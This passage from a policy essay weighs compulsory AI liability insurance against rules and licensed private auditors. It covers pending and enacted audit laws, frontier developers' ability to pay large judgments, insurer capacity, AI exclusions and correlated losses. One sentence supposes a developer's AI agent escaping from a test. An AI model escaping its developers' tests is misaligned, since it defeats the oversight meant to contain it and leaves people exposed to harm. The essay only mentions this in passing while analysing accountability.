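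Temporary programmes of this kind tend to last. The terrorism backstop was due to expire at the end of 2027, but the House of Representatives passed a seven-year extension in June 2026 (Hemenway 2026, *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034*). The Senate passed its own seven-year extension by unanimous consent on 28 September (Hemenway 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*), though the two bills still differed on key thresholds (Rosanes 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). Trout wants any AI programme to have an expiry date so that private insurers take over more of the risk as they learn to price it, and he names the terrorism act and Price-Anderson as precedents. Congress has extended Price-Anderson's authority to cover new reactors five times, most recently until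 2065.

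## The case for public rules or licensed auditors instead

Most of the schemes described so far depend on charging each developer for its own risk, and some insurance scholars doubt that insurers would do this well. Daniel Schwarcz, who teaches insurance law at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff, who teaches cybersecurity policy at the Fletcher School, want the state to require reports, tests and audits before anything goes wrong. Others want licensed private auditors to judge whether frontier developers are safe, and some would shield developers from lawsuits if they pass.

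Scholars debated insurers' role as regulators before the question arose for AI. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers often do a regulator's job, and can do it better than the government. Insurers inspect clients and set conditions, and they learn what causes accidents from many clients' claims.

Kenneth Abraham and Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers seldom reduce risk much in practice. Learning how careful a client is costs money, and an insurer can stay in business without knowing, as long as its premiums cover its claims on average. Suppose half of an insurer's clients each cost it $10m a year in claims and the other half each cost it $30m. The insurer breaks even by charging everyone $20m, and no client can lower its premium by becoming safer. A rival could win the careful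 clients with a lower price, but only if it spent less than $10m on inspections for each one it won.

### Why insurers might not make AI safer

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) apply this scepticism to AI, expecting insurers to set premiums by a company's size and industry, as they say most cyber insurers do. They develop the argument in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025).

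An insurer pays only if somebody can show that its client caused the harm. Schwarcz and Wolff give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to find a software flaw and write a program that exploits it. The victim and the insurer may never learn that AI was involved. Weil and Arnold, by contrast, expected that victims could generally trace harm to a particular system. Tracing seems more likely to succeed when a developer's own agent escapes from a test, because the developer has records of what it did.

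The law is also unsettled. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the policy writer Dean Ball writes that American software companies have mostly avoided liability for accidents because they disclaim it in their contracts with users and because lawyers have struggled to say what a careful software developer would have done. Ball doubts that this protection will last for AI. But while it lasts, developers will owe little and their premiums will be low, however dangerous their systems are.

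Schwarcz and Wolff also argue that insurers would lack much of the data they need. Companies don't have to report most AI incidents and have good reason to hide them, so outsiders learn mainly about failures that couldn't be concealed. An insurer may even prefer not to record the details of a claim, because the victims' lawyers could obtain them. Self-driving cars are an exception, since crashes are public and common enough to study. Incidents in which AI helps someone make a biological weapon may always be rare, and AI systems change so quickly that old incidents may be of little help in predicting new ones.

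Insurers would also struggle to judge a particular developer's risk. Few employ people who can examine an AI system, and Schwarcz and Wolff expect clients and brokers to press for assessments that intrude as little as possible. Many cyber insurers rely on long questionnaires for this reason, although the answers often don't show how well a safeguard works. An insurer that insisted on a closer look could lose the client to a competitor. Even a good inspector would not know which safeguards to require, because experts agree on little beyond broad ideas such as testing and audits.

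They expect insurers to avoid the largest losses as well. A few companies supply the AI models that most others rely on, so one fault could produce claims from many policyholders at once. Insurers are likely to exclude such events or limit how much cover they sell, and some companies may then ignore the danger. The market has started to move in this direction. CSIS cites an April 2026 press report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

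Their last objection, which Trout shares, is that an insurer can cut its costs without preventing harm, by making its clients harder to sue. For example, it might require safeguards that look good to a jury but do little to prevent harm.

If Schwarcz and Wolff are right about premiums, compulsory insurance could do more damage than they claim. In Shavell's model, a flat premium makes developers less careful about the losses they could have paid themselves.

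Their argument is strongest against a market of many clients with small policies. Under a $100m policy, an insurer that cuts the yearly probability of a large accident by one percentage point saves $1m a year on average, which wouldn't pay for much inspection. Under the $2bn policy that Trout proposes, it saves $20m, and a specialised insurer with five such clients could afford a staff of engineers. This doesn't answer the objection that nobody knows which safeguards work, but Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that it applies to regulators too.

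### Rules and reports before an accident

Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require companies to report AI harms and carry out audits and tests. They praise California's SB 53, adopted in September 2025, which makes large AI companies report their risks and safeguards. An earlier bill, SB 1047, relied more on liability, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, said he had moved the emphasis to transparency.

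Reports would show which incidents happen and which safeguards fail. A regulator can demand this information from every company, while an insurer that demands too much can lose the client. Schwarcz and Wolff regret that the United States spent years hoping insurers would gather such data on cyberattacks and passed a federal reporting law only in 2022. Earlier reporting, they argue, would have improved cyber insurance. Their proposal could therefore also help a later insurance mandate, and a legislature could reasonably require reports now and insurance once insurers had enough data.

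Reporting alone gives a developer little reason to spend money on safety. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1m for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1bn of damage. In the running example, a precaution against a $100bn accident costs $300m a year. No developer would buy it to avoid a $1m penalty, although bad publicity might persuade some. To get developers to take such precautions, the state would have to require them, and its officials would need to know which were worth the cost. Developers know more about that than officials do, which was Shavell's reason for preferring liability in such cases.

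### Licensed private auditors

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed what they call regulatory markets. The government would decide the level of safety it wanted and license private regulators to achieve it. Every developer would have to buy oversight from one of them. If the government required the yearly chance of an accident killing more than 50 people to stay below one in 100,000, for example, one regulator might test models before release while another monitored them in use. The regulators would compete to find methods that worked and cost less.

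Ball supports a version of licensed auditing that he calls private governance. According to Weil, Ball compares it to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom has turned it into a model bill. American bills call the auditors independent verification organizations. Supporters argue that private auditors understand the technology better than officials do and can update their standards faster than a legislature can amend a law.

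Auditors have an important advantage over insurers for risks too extreme to insure. They can object to a danger of any size, including one that would leave nobody alive to file a claim, whereas a premium reflects only the losses that the policy would pay.

Two states have passed laws on such auditors, and a federal bill is pending.

| | FRONTIER Act (federal) | Connecticut pilot | California SB 813 |
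|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In committee in September 2026 | Law, running from July 2027 to June 2030 | Law, in effect from January 2027 |
| Who approves auditors | Commerce Department | Department of Consumer Protection, at most five | Government Operations Agency |
| Must developers hire one? | Yes, the largest | No | No |
| Effect on lawsuits | Protects the auditor from almost all suits over a catastrophe | Developer can use a favourable finding as evidence in some private suits | An audit is relevant but does not decide the case |

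The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require audits of developers that had more than $5bn in revenue and spent at least $10bn on AI development over the previous three years. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. The auditor would have to send a report to the developer and the Commerce Department at least every six months. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy and explain what it would do about any recommendations.

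The bill also contains much of what Schwarcz and Wolff want. Frontier developers would have to report serious safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could order the developer to stop building or releasing the model, or even using it internally. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as introduced on 23 July 2026 and sent to two House committees.

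That part of the bill fines developers up to $1m a day for refusing to hire an auditor, withholding information from it or failing to answer its report. A developer that answered honestly and rejected the advice would not owe that fine. Unless the Commerce Department wrote stricter rules, developers would face little pressure to follow an auditor's recommendation until the danger became imminent or the published report embarrassed them.

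### Protection from lawsuits

A developer has little reason to volunteer for an audit, so some versions of the model reward those that do with a liability shield, a legal rule that limits victims' ability to sue. Ball fears that unrestricted lawsuits would harm AI as he thinks they have harmed other industries. He describes two compromises. In the first, developers would accept a central regulator in exchange for full or partial protection from lawsuits. The regulator could be a government agency or a private body like the one that oversees American securities brokers. In the second, the industry or a standards body would write a list of best practices, and developers that followed it would be protected from lawsuits. A company that preferred its own methods could ignore the list and rely on insurance.

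Ball also suggests that developers and business customers could divide responsibility through contracts that their AI systems negotiate, and that developers who took part would be protected from other claims. One reader replied that this misses the hardest cases, in which the victim has no contract with the developer. Ball's contracts could include payments for outsiders, but the outsiders would have no part in negotiating those payments. Ball excludes catastrophes from this scheme.

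Weil's complaint is that developers would do only what earns the shield. Suppose an accident would cost $5bn, which the developer could pay, and a precaution would cut its yearly probability from 2% to 1%. Under strict liability, the precaution is worth $50m a year to the developer. If certification gives complete immunity, the precaution's value to the developer depends on the auditor's list. It is worth nothing if the list omits it and up to $100m a year if the list includes it, since without the certificate the developer would expect to pay 2% of $5bn.

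A voluntary scheme would work worst for the largest accidents. In the $100bn example, the developer has only $10bn to lose, so complete immunity is worth at most $200m a year to it. If the auditor required the $300m precaution, the developer would be better off without the certificate. The judgment-proof problem therefore weakens the incentive from immunity just as it weakens the incentive from liability, and a legislature worried about catastrophes would have to make the audits compulsory.

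Ball's best argument for a liability shield is that liability only weakly deters extreme risks, because managers tend to put them aside when the costs are so large. If so, the public loses little by giving up liability for extreme accidents, provided that the auditor demands the right precautions. It would lose much more by giving up liability for smaller accidents, which developers can pay for. A complete shield would also leave a liability insurer with almost nothing to cover, so its premium would no longer reflect the developer's conduct.

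The two states have given certified developers much less than immunity. Connecticut's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) lets a developer show a court that it passed an audit, but only when a private plaintiff sues over an injury or property damage of a kind the auditor checked for. The audit does not affect suits brought by the state. A developer that acted recklessly, misled the auditor or ignored a required correction cannot use the audit result at all.

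California enacted SB 813 in 2026 after the legislature removed its shield for certified developers. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version would have had the attorney general approve the auditors, and courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The legislature removed both provisions. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the final text, records that the state Senate accepted the last amendments on 30 August by 37 votes to none and that Newsom signed the bill on 9 September. Weil, whose description of the bill fits the early version, had written at the end of July that it had failed that session.

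Under the law as signed, California has until the start of 2028 to decide who qualifies as an auditor, and no developer has to hire one. The release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the framework the first in the nation, although Connecticut had passed its pilot in the spring. CIO Dive reported that on the same day Newsom signed a companion bill creating a state registry of AI auditors.

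### Choosing and paying the judge

In all three schemes the developer would choose the auditor. Weil compares this to credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies selling bonds chose which agency would grade the bonds, so agencies had a reason to grade generously to win business. Weil expects AI developers to look for lenient auditors in the same way, so competition would lower the standards that supporters count on it to improve.

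Supporters reply that the government would license the auditors and could take the licence away. How well that works depends partly on how many clients an auditor has. Suppose an auditor earns $20m a year from each of five developers, and an honest report would be harsh enough to make one of them leave. Honesty would cost it $20m a year, while losing its licence would cost it the full $100m. It is financially better off being honest only if leniency carries more than a 20% chance of losing the licence. With two clients, the chance would have to exceed 50%. Few companies would meet the federal bill's thresholds, so most auditors would have few clients.

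Weil answers that the government could catch lenient auditors only if it had experts able to question their judgment and enough independence to resist powerful companies. If it had those, he argues, it would have much less reason to use private auditors.

The federal bill gives supporters a better reply than a bare threat to revoke licences. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an auditor's licence if a model the auditor had approved turned out to lack adequate protection against catastrophe, even if no accident had happened. The auditor could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the fault and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Auditors would therefore have a reason to record every serious problem they found. The department could also order a new assessment at any time to check an earlier one. An insurer, by contrast, learns that it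 was too lenient only when a claim arrives, which may be too late for a rare catastrophe.

The same bill weakens the auditors' incentives in another way. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed auditor only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, not for carelessness, and they would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The protection may be necessary, because few firms would examine a frontier developer if one mistake could cost them billions of dollars. But it leaves the auditor with only its licence and reputation at stake. Weil, by contrast, would let courts hold insurers liable for false risk assessments.

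A legislature could reduce the conflict of interest by having the government assign auditors and pay them from a fee on developers. California's law forbids any payment that depends on the result of an audit, and the federal bill has a similar rule for the yearly audits of a wider group of developers. Neither rule would stop a developer from hiring a different auditor next time. The bill would leave detailed conflict-of-interest rules to the Commerce Department. It would also have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, report every year on whether the private auditors were independent of the industry.

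The government would need some experts under Weil's own proposal too, because he wants public oversight of the most extreme risks. The federal bill would give government experts a harder task than checking whether an auditor had followed its procedures. The bill treats a model as adequately protected when its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. To revoke a licence on that ground, officials would have to estimate for themselves how likely a catastrophe is and how much harm it would do.

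## How large a loss developers and insurers could pay

How much money developers and insurers have affects which companies an insurance mandate would influence and how much of the possible harm premiums would reflect. The leading AI developers have become much richer since Weil and Trout first proposed compulsory insurance, but insurers still sell very little cover for AI.

### Could each developer pay $20bn?

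In 2025, Trout examined which developers a $20bn judgment would bankrupt. He based that figure on the insurance market, where the biggest liability policies he found, for airlines and nuclear operators, had limits in the low billions, and some companies combine several policies. He therefore did not have to estimate how much harm an AI accident would do, but his analysis does not cover accidents that cost more than $20bn.

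He was sure that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could pay, but less sure about the startups. The four large companies each had yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic was then worth about $60bn, with sales of about $2bn a year. OpenAI was worth $300bn but had lost about $5bn in 2024. Most of what these startups owned was software, knowledge and reputation, which sell for little when a company fails. Their staff could also leave for a competitor, because California does not enforce noncompete agreements. More than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave in 2023 when the board tried to remove Sam Altman.

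Anthropic would now pass the test easily. In the autumn of 2026 it filed an S-1, the registration statement an American company must publish before it first sells shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the company had $112.4bn in cash and $19.3bn in short-term investments at the end of June. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that it expected to receive about $79.4bn more from the share sale in November. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) adds $26bn of planned private share sales to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The total is about $237bn, before subtracting what Anthropic has spent since June.

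OpenAI is still private, so its finances are harder to see. It said it ended September with more than $130bn "on its balance sheet", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). That figure could be cash or total assets. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) cites a report that the company would burn $45bn in 2026 and another $40bn in 2027. A $20bn judgment would therefore equal about five months of cash burn at the 2026 rate. OpenAI could pay that now, but perhaps not in 2029 if investors stopped funding it.

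xAI now belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which raised $75bn when it listed in June. Financial Express' *SpaceX's AI boom pays off* (2026) reports that SpaceX made a profit of $4.4bn between July and September and spent $19.6bn on equipment and buildings in the same three months. SpaceX could probably find $20bn, but a parent company does not usually have to pay its subsidiary's debts. Victims might have to show that SpaceX itself, and not only xAI, was responsible for the model. Trout had counted Musk's personal fortune, then about $374bn, in xAI's favour, though Musk would not owe the company's debts either.

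| Developer | Trout's answer in mid-2025 | Resources in late 2026 | Could it pay $20bn now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Only if investors helped | About $237bn, including the share sales | Yes |
| OpenAI | Only if investors helped | More than $130bn in cash or other assets | Yes, while its funding lasts |
| xAI | Better placed than other startups | Belongs to SpaceX, which raised $75bn in June | Probably, if SpaceX has to pay |
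| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Yes | Hundreds of billions each in 2025 | Yes |
| Smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere | Probably not | Yearly sales of $100m or less in 2025 | Probably not |

The developer in the earlier examples has $10bn to lose, much less than any of the leading companies now has. If Anthropic could cause the same $100bn accident, the precaution that cuts the accident's yearly probability from 2% to 1% would save it $1bn a year in expected liability, so it would pay $300m for the precaution even without insurance.

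### Why a valuation is not money for victims

A company's market value, the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares, doesn't measure the cash it has to pay for an accident. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5tn when it sold shares at $83 each, but it received money only for the new shares it sold. On the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. That fall cut Anthropic's market value by about $260bn, more than all the cash it had, but the company itself lost no money.

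To pay a judgment larger than its cash, a developer would have to borrow or sell more shares just after the accident. Suppose a company worth $1.5tn, including $237bn in cash, owes victims $600bn and so needs another $363bn. If investors still value the rest of the business at about $1.26tn, they could profit by supplying the money in exchange for less than a third of the company. But if the accident has cut that value by three-quarters, because customers have left or the government has banned the company's best model, the whole company would be worth only about $316bn after paying the victims, so investors wouldn't put in $363bn.

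The company's existing shareholders could lose the value of their shares but would owe the victims nothing more. A bankruptcy court could turn some of the company's remaining value into compensation by giving the victims shares in the reorganised company, but they would receive the shares late, and the shares' value would depend on how investors valued the company after the disaster.

Victims would also have to share the money with suppliers. Anthropic has promised at least $111bn to Google, $110bn to Amazon and $31bn to Microsoft for cloud computing, whether or not it uses the capacity. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports a further agreement with SpaceX for up to $120.5bn, or about $3.1bn a month once all the computers are running. The Wall Street Journal put Anthropic's cloud agreements at around $450bn over seven to ten years,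 most of which it cannot cancel, and thezvi puts its commitments at roughly $800bn.

In an American bankruptcy, injured people usually rank alongside suppliers whose contracts the company has broken, and behind lenders that hold collateral. If victims were owed $300bn and suppliers $150bn, a company with $237bn to divide between them would pay both groups about 53 cents on the dollar, so the victims would receive $158bn. Without the suppliers' claims, they would have received all $237bn. Lenders already see some danger in Anthropic, whose bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade.

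OpenAI has made around $750bn of similar commitments through the end of the decade, while its revenue between July and September was about $10bn, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reported that in June the company had no debt and was spending only $46m a quarter on equipment and buildings. A company without debt has no lenders to repay before it compensates victims. But if it rents almost all of its computers, it would have little to sell to compensate them once its cash ran out.

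### What insurers will sell

Insurers could not come close to providing $20bn for an AI accident in 2026. Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, sells a policy against errors by AI models for up to $50m, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, give the same limit for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, and $25m for Armilla, another specialist. They found 14 products that openly cover some AI risk. A developer that could buy all 14, each with a $50m limit, would have $700m of cover, about a third of the smallest limit Trout wants the law to require.

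Many of these products also cover the wrong kind of harm for a mandate aimed at catastrophes. Munich Re's product, which dates from 2018, pays when a model stops performing as well as a company promised its customers. Others cover losses from facts a model invents or from copyright claims.

The best-known figure for a frontier developer's insurance cover is about $300m, for OpenAI. The figure is disputed, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI* attributes it to a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources. According to the same report, OpenAI was considering setting aside some of its investors' money to cover lawsuits, and Anthropic was using its own resources to help fund a $1.5bn settlement. That settlement was five times OpenAI's reported cover, and it did not involve a catastrophe.

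The $300m is consistent with the few hundred million dollars of cover that insurers told Trout they might offer. The top of the price range they gave him was 10% of the limit a year. With no loading, that would be the right price for a developer that used up its policy once a decade. Insurers probably expect accidents to be rarer and add a large loading because they are unsure.

Price does not seem to be keeping the market small. A $2bn policy with a 10% annual premium would cost OpenAI $200m a year, less than 0.5% of the cash it expected to use up in 2026. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told reporters that the biggest AI companies are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "doesn't exist on planet Earth". He gains from talk of a shortage, but insurers with more capital than his have not rushed to offer that cover. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's insurance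 brokerage, also said there was too little capacity, but he thought that was changing.

Anthropic told its investors much the same. The National Law Review quotes the S-1, in which the company warns that no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic adds that it may not be able to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Companies tend to list everything that could go wrong, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes an expert on share sales who says that long lists are common. Still, the warning is a problem for proposals for a mandate with a high limit, because it comes from one of the companies that would have to buy the policy.

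### The exclusions

While a few insurers add cover for AI, many others are moving to exclude it from ordinary business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative-AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. A filing only permits the insurer to use the wording. AIG and Chubb, for example, have that option, and Bloomberg Law describes the use of such exclusions so far as limited.

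A policy's wording can matter more than its limit. An exclusion of claims "for" AI output removes much less cover than an exclusion of claims "arising out of" it, which an insurer could use to reject a loss in which AI played a minor part. Policies written for AI can have gaps too. Some cover only models that the client has declared in advance and uses for their declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems whose behaviour the client cannot explain. Nobody can fully explain the behaviour of a frontier model, so a policy with that exclusion might cover very little of its developer's liability. If a legislature set a minimum limit but left the wording to insurers, the policies it required might also cover very little.

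Older exclusions already remove coverage for many of the disasters that worry supporters of a mandate. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also cap the payout for a single error far below the policy's total limit. If a policy has a total limit of $100m but pays at most $5m per error, and one error leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer owes at most $5m for all of them.

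Some insurance policies neither explicitly cover AI nor exclude it. Insurers call this silent cover, and the broker Aon estimates that it accounts for more than 90% of the AI risks that insurance covers. If an AI agent deletes a hospital's records, for example, the hospital's cyber insurer may have to pay even though it did not consider AI when it set the premium. Insurers therefore do not know how much they would owe under existing policies after a large AI failure.

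### One fault, thousands of claims

American property and casualty insurers, which cover almost everything except life and health, had a combined surplus of about $1.1tn in 2023. The surplus is what remains of their assets after they have set aside money for the claims they expect. $20bn is less than 2% of that, but the surplus also supports every home, car and business policy in the country. Trout estimates that the total coverage under those policies is between $30tn and $45tn, or roughly $27 to $41 for each dollar of surplus. Insurers can cover this much because few policyholders suffer large losses in the same year.

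Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 businesses a policy with a $50m limit against failures of the AI they use, and each has a 1% yearly chance of a loss that uses up its limit. The insurer expects to pay for ten losses a year, or $500m. The losses could be independent, or all 1,000 businesses could use the same model and a single fault could cause every loss.

| | Unrelated losses | One shared fault |
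|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $500m | $500m |
| Claims in a bad year | About $1bn (20 losses) | $50bn (1,000 losses) |
| Chance of a worse year | Less than 1 in 500 | None, but the bad year itself comes 1 year in 100 |
| Yearly cost of holding capital for the bad year, at 10% | $100m | $5bn |
| Price per policy that covers claims and capital | $0.6m | $5.5m |

The businesses face the same danger in both versions, but the shared fault makes their cover about nine times as expensive. A $1bn claim from one very large client would cost the insurer no more than an ordinary bad year in the first version, and reinsurers could divide it among themselves. But if a fault in a popular model harms thousands of businesses at once, reinsurers will face claims from many insurers and may have nobody left to share them with.

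Leung and colleagues regard this concentration on a few AI models as the only really new insurance problem that AI creates. They judge each danger by the conditions that make a risk insurable, such as independent losses, a limit on the largest possible loss, and premiums that clients can afford. Errors like invented facts meet all the conditions, but the failure of a model that many businesses share violates the three listed here. None of the products they examined covers losses that build up across many insurers' clients.

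The limit on a developer's policy gives its insurer some protection against this problem. If 1,000 businesses sue one developer, the insurer pays up to the limit once, not 1,000 times. But the insurer may also cover many of those businesses, and it has to count all of those policies together when it decides how much cover to sell the developer. Selling to several developers does not spread the risk much if their models share a weakness, because a method that makes one company's model help with an attack may also work on the others.

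An insurer that excludes AI from its ordinary policies can probably afford to offer developers higher limits, because claims over a faulty model can then reach it only through the developer's policy. Trout's proposal that victims should be able to sue only the developer would have a similar effect. In both cases the businesses that use AI would lose some protection, which a high limit on the developer's policy would have to replace. Critics of the exclusions overlook their effect on developers' limits. Marsh told insurers in a letter that excluding AI would be a backward step, and it plans to steer clients towards insurers that don't, which is good advice for a business that uses AI.

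### What compulsory cover adds for a rich developer

In Shavell's model, compulsory insurance corrects the carelessness of firms that cannot pay for the harm they might do. A developer that can pay does not have this problem, and insuring it adds moral hazard if the insurer cannot observe its care.

When an accident would cost more than the developer can pay, the policy still helps, but how much depends on the size of its limit relative to the developer's own money. Suppose an accident would cost $1tn, and a precaution would cut its yearly probability from 2% to 1%. The precaution would be worth $10bn a year to society.

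| Developer's own money | Precaution saves it, uninsured | With $20bn of cover and a risk-based premium |
|---|---|---|
| $10bn | $100m a year | $300m a year |
| $200bn | $2bn a year | $2.2bn a year |

The policy triples the poorer developer's incentive to take the precaution. It changes the richer developer's decision only if the precaution costs between $2bn and $2.2bn a year. With a $2bn policy, that range would be only $20m wide.

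Even this small effect disappears if the law lets a developer count its own money towards the required amount, as Weil suggested when he said that a well-funded developer could insure itself. Anthropic could meet a $20bn requirement from its bank account. Such a rule would change Anthropic's behaviour only if the requirement exceeded the company's own resources, and no insurer sells cover on that scale.

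A developer's market value also affects its incentive to take care, though it is of little use to victims. If a $2tn judgment bankrupted a company worth $1.5tn, shareholders would lose the full $1.5tn, even though most of it was never cash. A company that cared fully about its shareholders would therefore take as much care as if it had $1.5tn to lose, and a $20bn policy would make even less difference. Trout similarly criticises the simple model for ignoring future profits and everything else a company loses by going bankrupt. Weil is still right that even the richest developer could not pay for losses on the scale of COVID-19.

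Trout's narrow mandate would apply to a few companies at the very frontier, most of which could pay for a $20bn accident themselves. The judgment-proof problem is most serious for smaller developers. Trout expects insurers to reduce it reliably for those firms, but his preferred mandate would exclude most of them. A developer with $1bn could do a lot of harm by publishing a model that others can misuse, and even a $500m policy would raise the amount at stake from $1bn to $1.5bn.

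For the richest companies, a mandate would matter mainly for the inspections and conditions that come with the cover. Small policies may already bring some of these. Insurers often test an AI system before they cover it, and developers value a policy partly because it reassures investors that an outsider has examined the risk. It is unclear whether an insurer with only $50m to lose would examine a frontier model closely.

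### How much of the harm fits under the limit

The share of expected harm that an insurer would pay depends on how quickly accidents become rarer as they become larger. Nobody has measured this for AI, so the following calculation assumes that the chance of an accident costing more than a given amount is inversely proportional to that amount. It covers only accidents that cost at least $1bn, so one in ten costs more than $10bn and one in a hundred costs more than $100bn. It caps each loss at $16tn, the estimated loss from COVID-19 in the United States.

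An insurer's expected payment per accident is the sum, over every dollar up to the policy limit, of the chance that the loss reaches that dollar. Every accident causes a loss of at least $1bn, so the first $1bn of cover adds $1bn. Between $1bn and $2bn, the chance falls from 100% to 50%, and that part adds about $0.69bn (the natural logarithm of 2, in billions). With a limit of M billion dollars, where M is at least 1, the expected payment is 1 + ln M billion dollars. With a limit of $16tn, it is 1 + ln 16,000, or about $10.7bn.

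| Policy limit | Expected payment per accident | Share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| $50m (the most Munich Re sells) | $0.05bn | 0.5% |
| $500m (where Trout expects the market to fail) | $0.5bn | 5% |
| $2bn (his minimum for a mandate) | $1.69bn | 16% |
| $20bn (the most he thinks anyone can buy) | $4.00bn | 37% |
| $1.1tn (the whole surplus of US property and casualty insurers) | $8.00bn | 75% |

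Each doubling of the limit above $1bn adds $0.69bn to the expected payment but doubles the capital the insurer needs. Raising the limit from $2bn to $20bn covers another 21% of the harm and requires ten times the capital.

By the same formula, a developer with $200bn of its own would pay 59% of the expected harm without insurance, and a $20bn policy would raise the share that victims could collect to 60%. The same policy would raise the share from 31% to 41% for a developer with $10bn, and from 9% to 38% for one with $1bn.

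Trout attributes to Weil an arrangement in which the insurer pays only after the developer's assets run out. Under this arrangement, a rich developer's premium would depend very little on its risk. If the developer has $200bn, a $20bn policy pays out only in accidents that cost more than $200bn, or one accident in 200. The expected payment is about $95m per accident, or about $1m a year if the developer has a 1% yearly chance of an accident. Nearly all of the premium would be loading, the charge on top of expected claims, because the insurer would still need to have the $20bn available.

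All these percentages depend on the assumed pattern, and modest changes to it make a large difference.

| If an accident ten times as large is | Share under a $2bn limit | Share under a $20bn limit |
|---|---|---|
| about a third as likely | 0.7% | 3% |
| a tenth as likely (the assumption above) | 16% | 37% |
| about a thirtieth as likely | 53% | 86% |

If accidents quickly become rarer as their size increases, insurers could price most of the harm with limits that the market might one day supply. If the decline is slow, almost all of the harm comes from disasters that no insurer could pay for. The share of harm under a given limit also depends on the largest loss counted. Counting losses up to $80 quadrillion, the value of every human life at $10m each, would cut the share under a $20bn limit from 37% to 21%, even though only one accident in 80 million would be that large.

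## Whether premiums have followed real hazard in other industries

Even for losses within a policy limit, a premium gives a developer a reason to be careful only if it rises and falls with the danger. People on both sides of the argument about AI cite insurers' history with other hazards, some of them new and potentially ruinous at the time, but they don't always mean the same thing when they say that insurance worked or failed. An insurer can collect enough to pay all its claims and still charge a careful client as much as a careless one. It can also charge every client the right price without making any of them safer, if precautions cost more than the discounts they earn.

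The evidence is best on whether total premiums cover total claims, because insurers report both. The usual measure is the loss ratio, claims paid divided by premiums earned. Trout says insurers usually aim for 40% to 60%. Above 90%, they have probably charged too little or had an unusually bad year, and below 40%, they may be charging too much. The ratio doesn't show whether individual prices are right. In the earlier example, half of an insurer's clients cost it $10m a year each and the other half $30m each. Its loss ratio would be the same whether it charged every client $20m or charged each one what that client cost.

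### Cyber insurance since 2017

In 2017 the malicious programs WannaCry and NotPetya spread through computer networks around the world, costing insurers about $60m and $3bn respectively. Yet cyber insurers' loss ratio that year was only 32.4%, lower than in the years before, and their premiums stayed stable until 2019. Among insurers that sold the largest and most complex policies, only about one in twenty paid out more than it collected between 2015 and 2017. Even the worst hit rarely had loss ratios much above 130%, and they usually recovered within a year or two. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused insured losses of between $400m and $1.5bn, and early reports found no large rise in premiums. Trout concludes that cyber insurers have priced large incidents fairly well.

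His figures support a weaker conclusion. By his standard, a ratio of 32.4% suggests that cyber insurers were charging too much in the year of the worst attack. Cyber insurers also escaped much of the damage because it fell on other insurers. Failure First's *The Insurance Industry’s Next Silent Crisis*, a blog post, reports that large cyber losses in 2017 hit general liability, property and marine cargo policies whose wording did not mention cyberattacks. Merck's $1.4bn claim, nearly half of the NotPetya total, was against its property insurers. Trout acknowledges that cyber insurers also protected themselves with exclusions and low limits on catastrophic losses.

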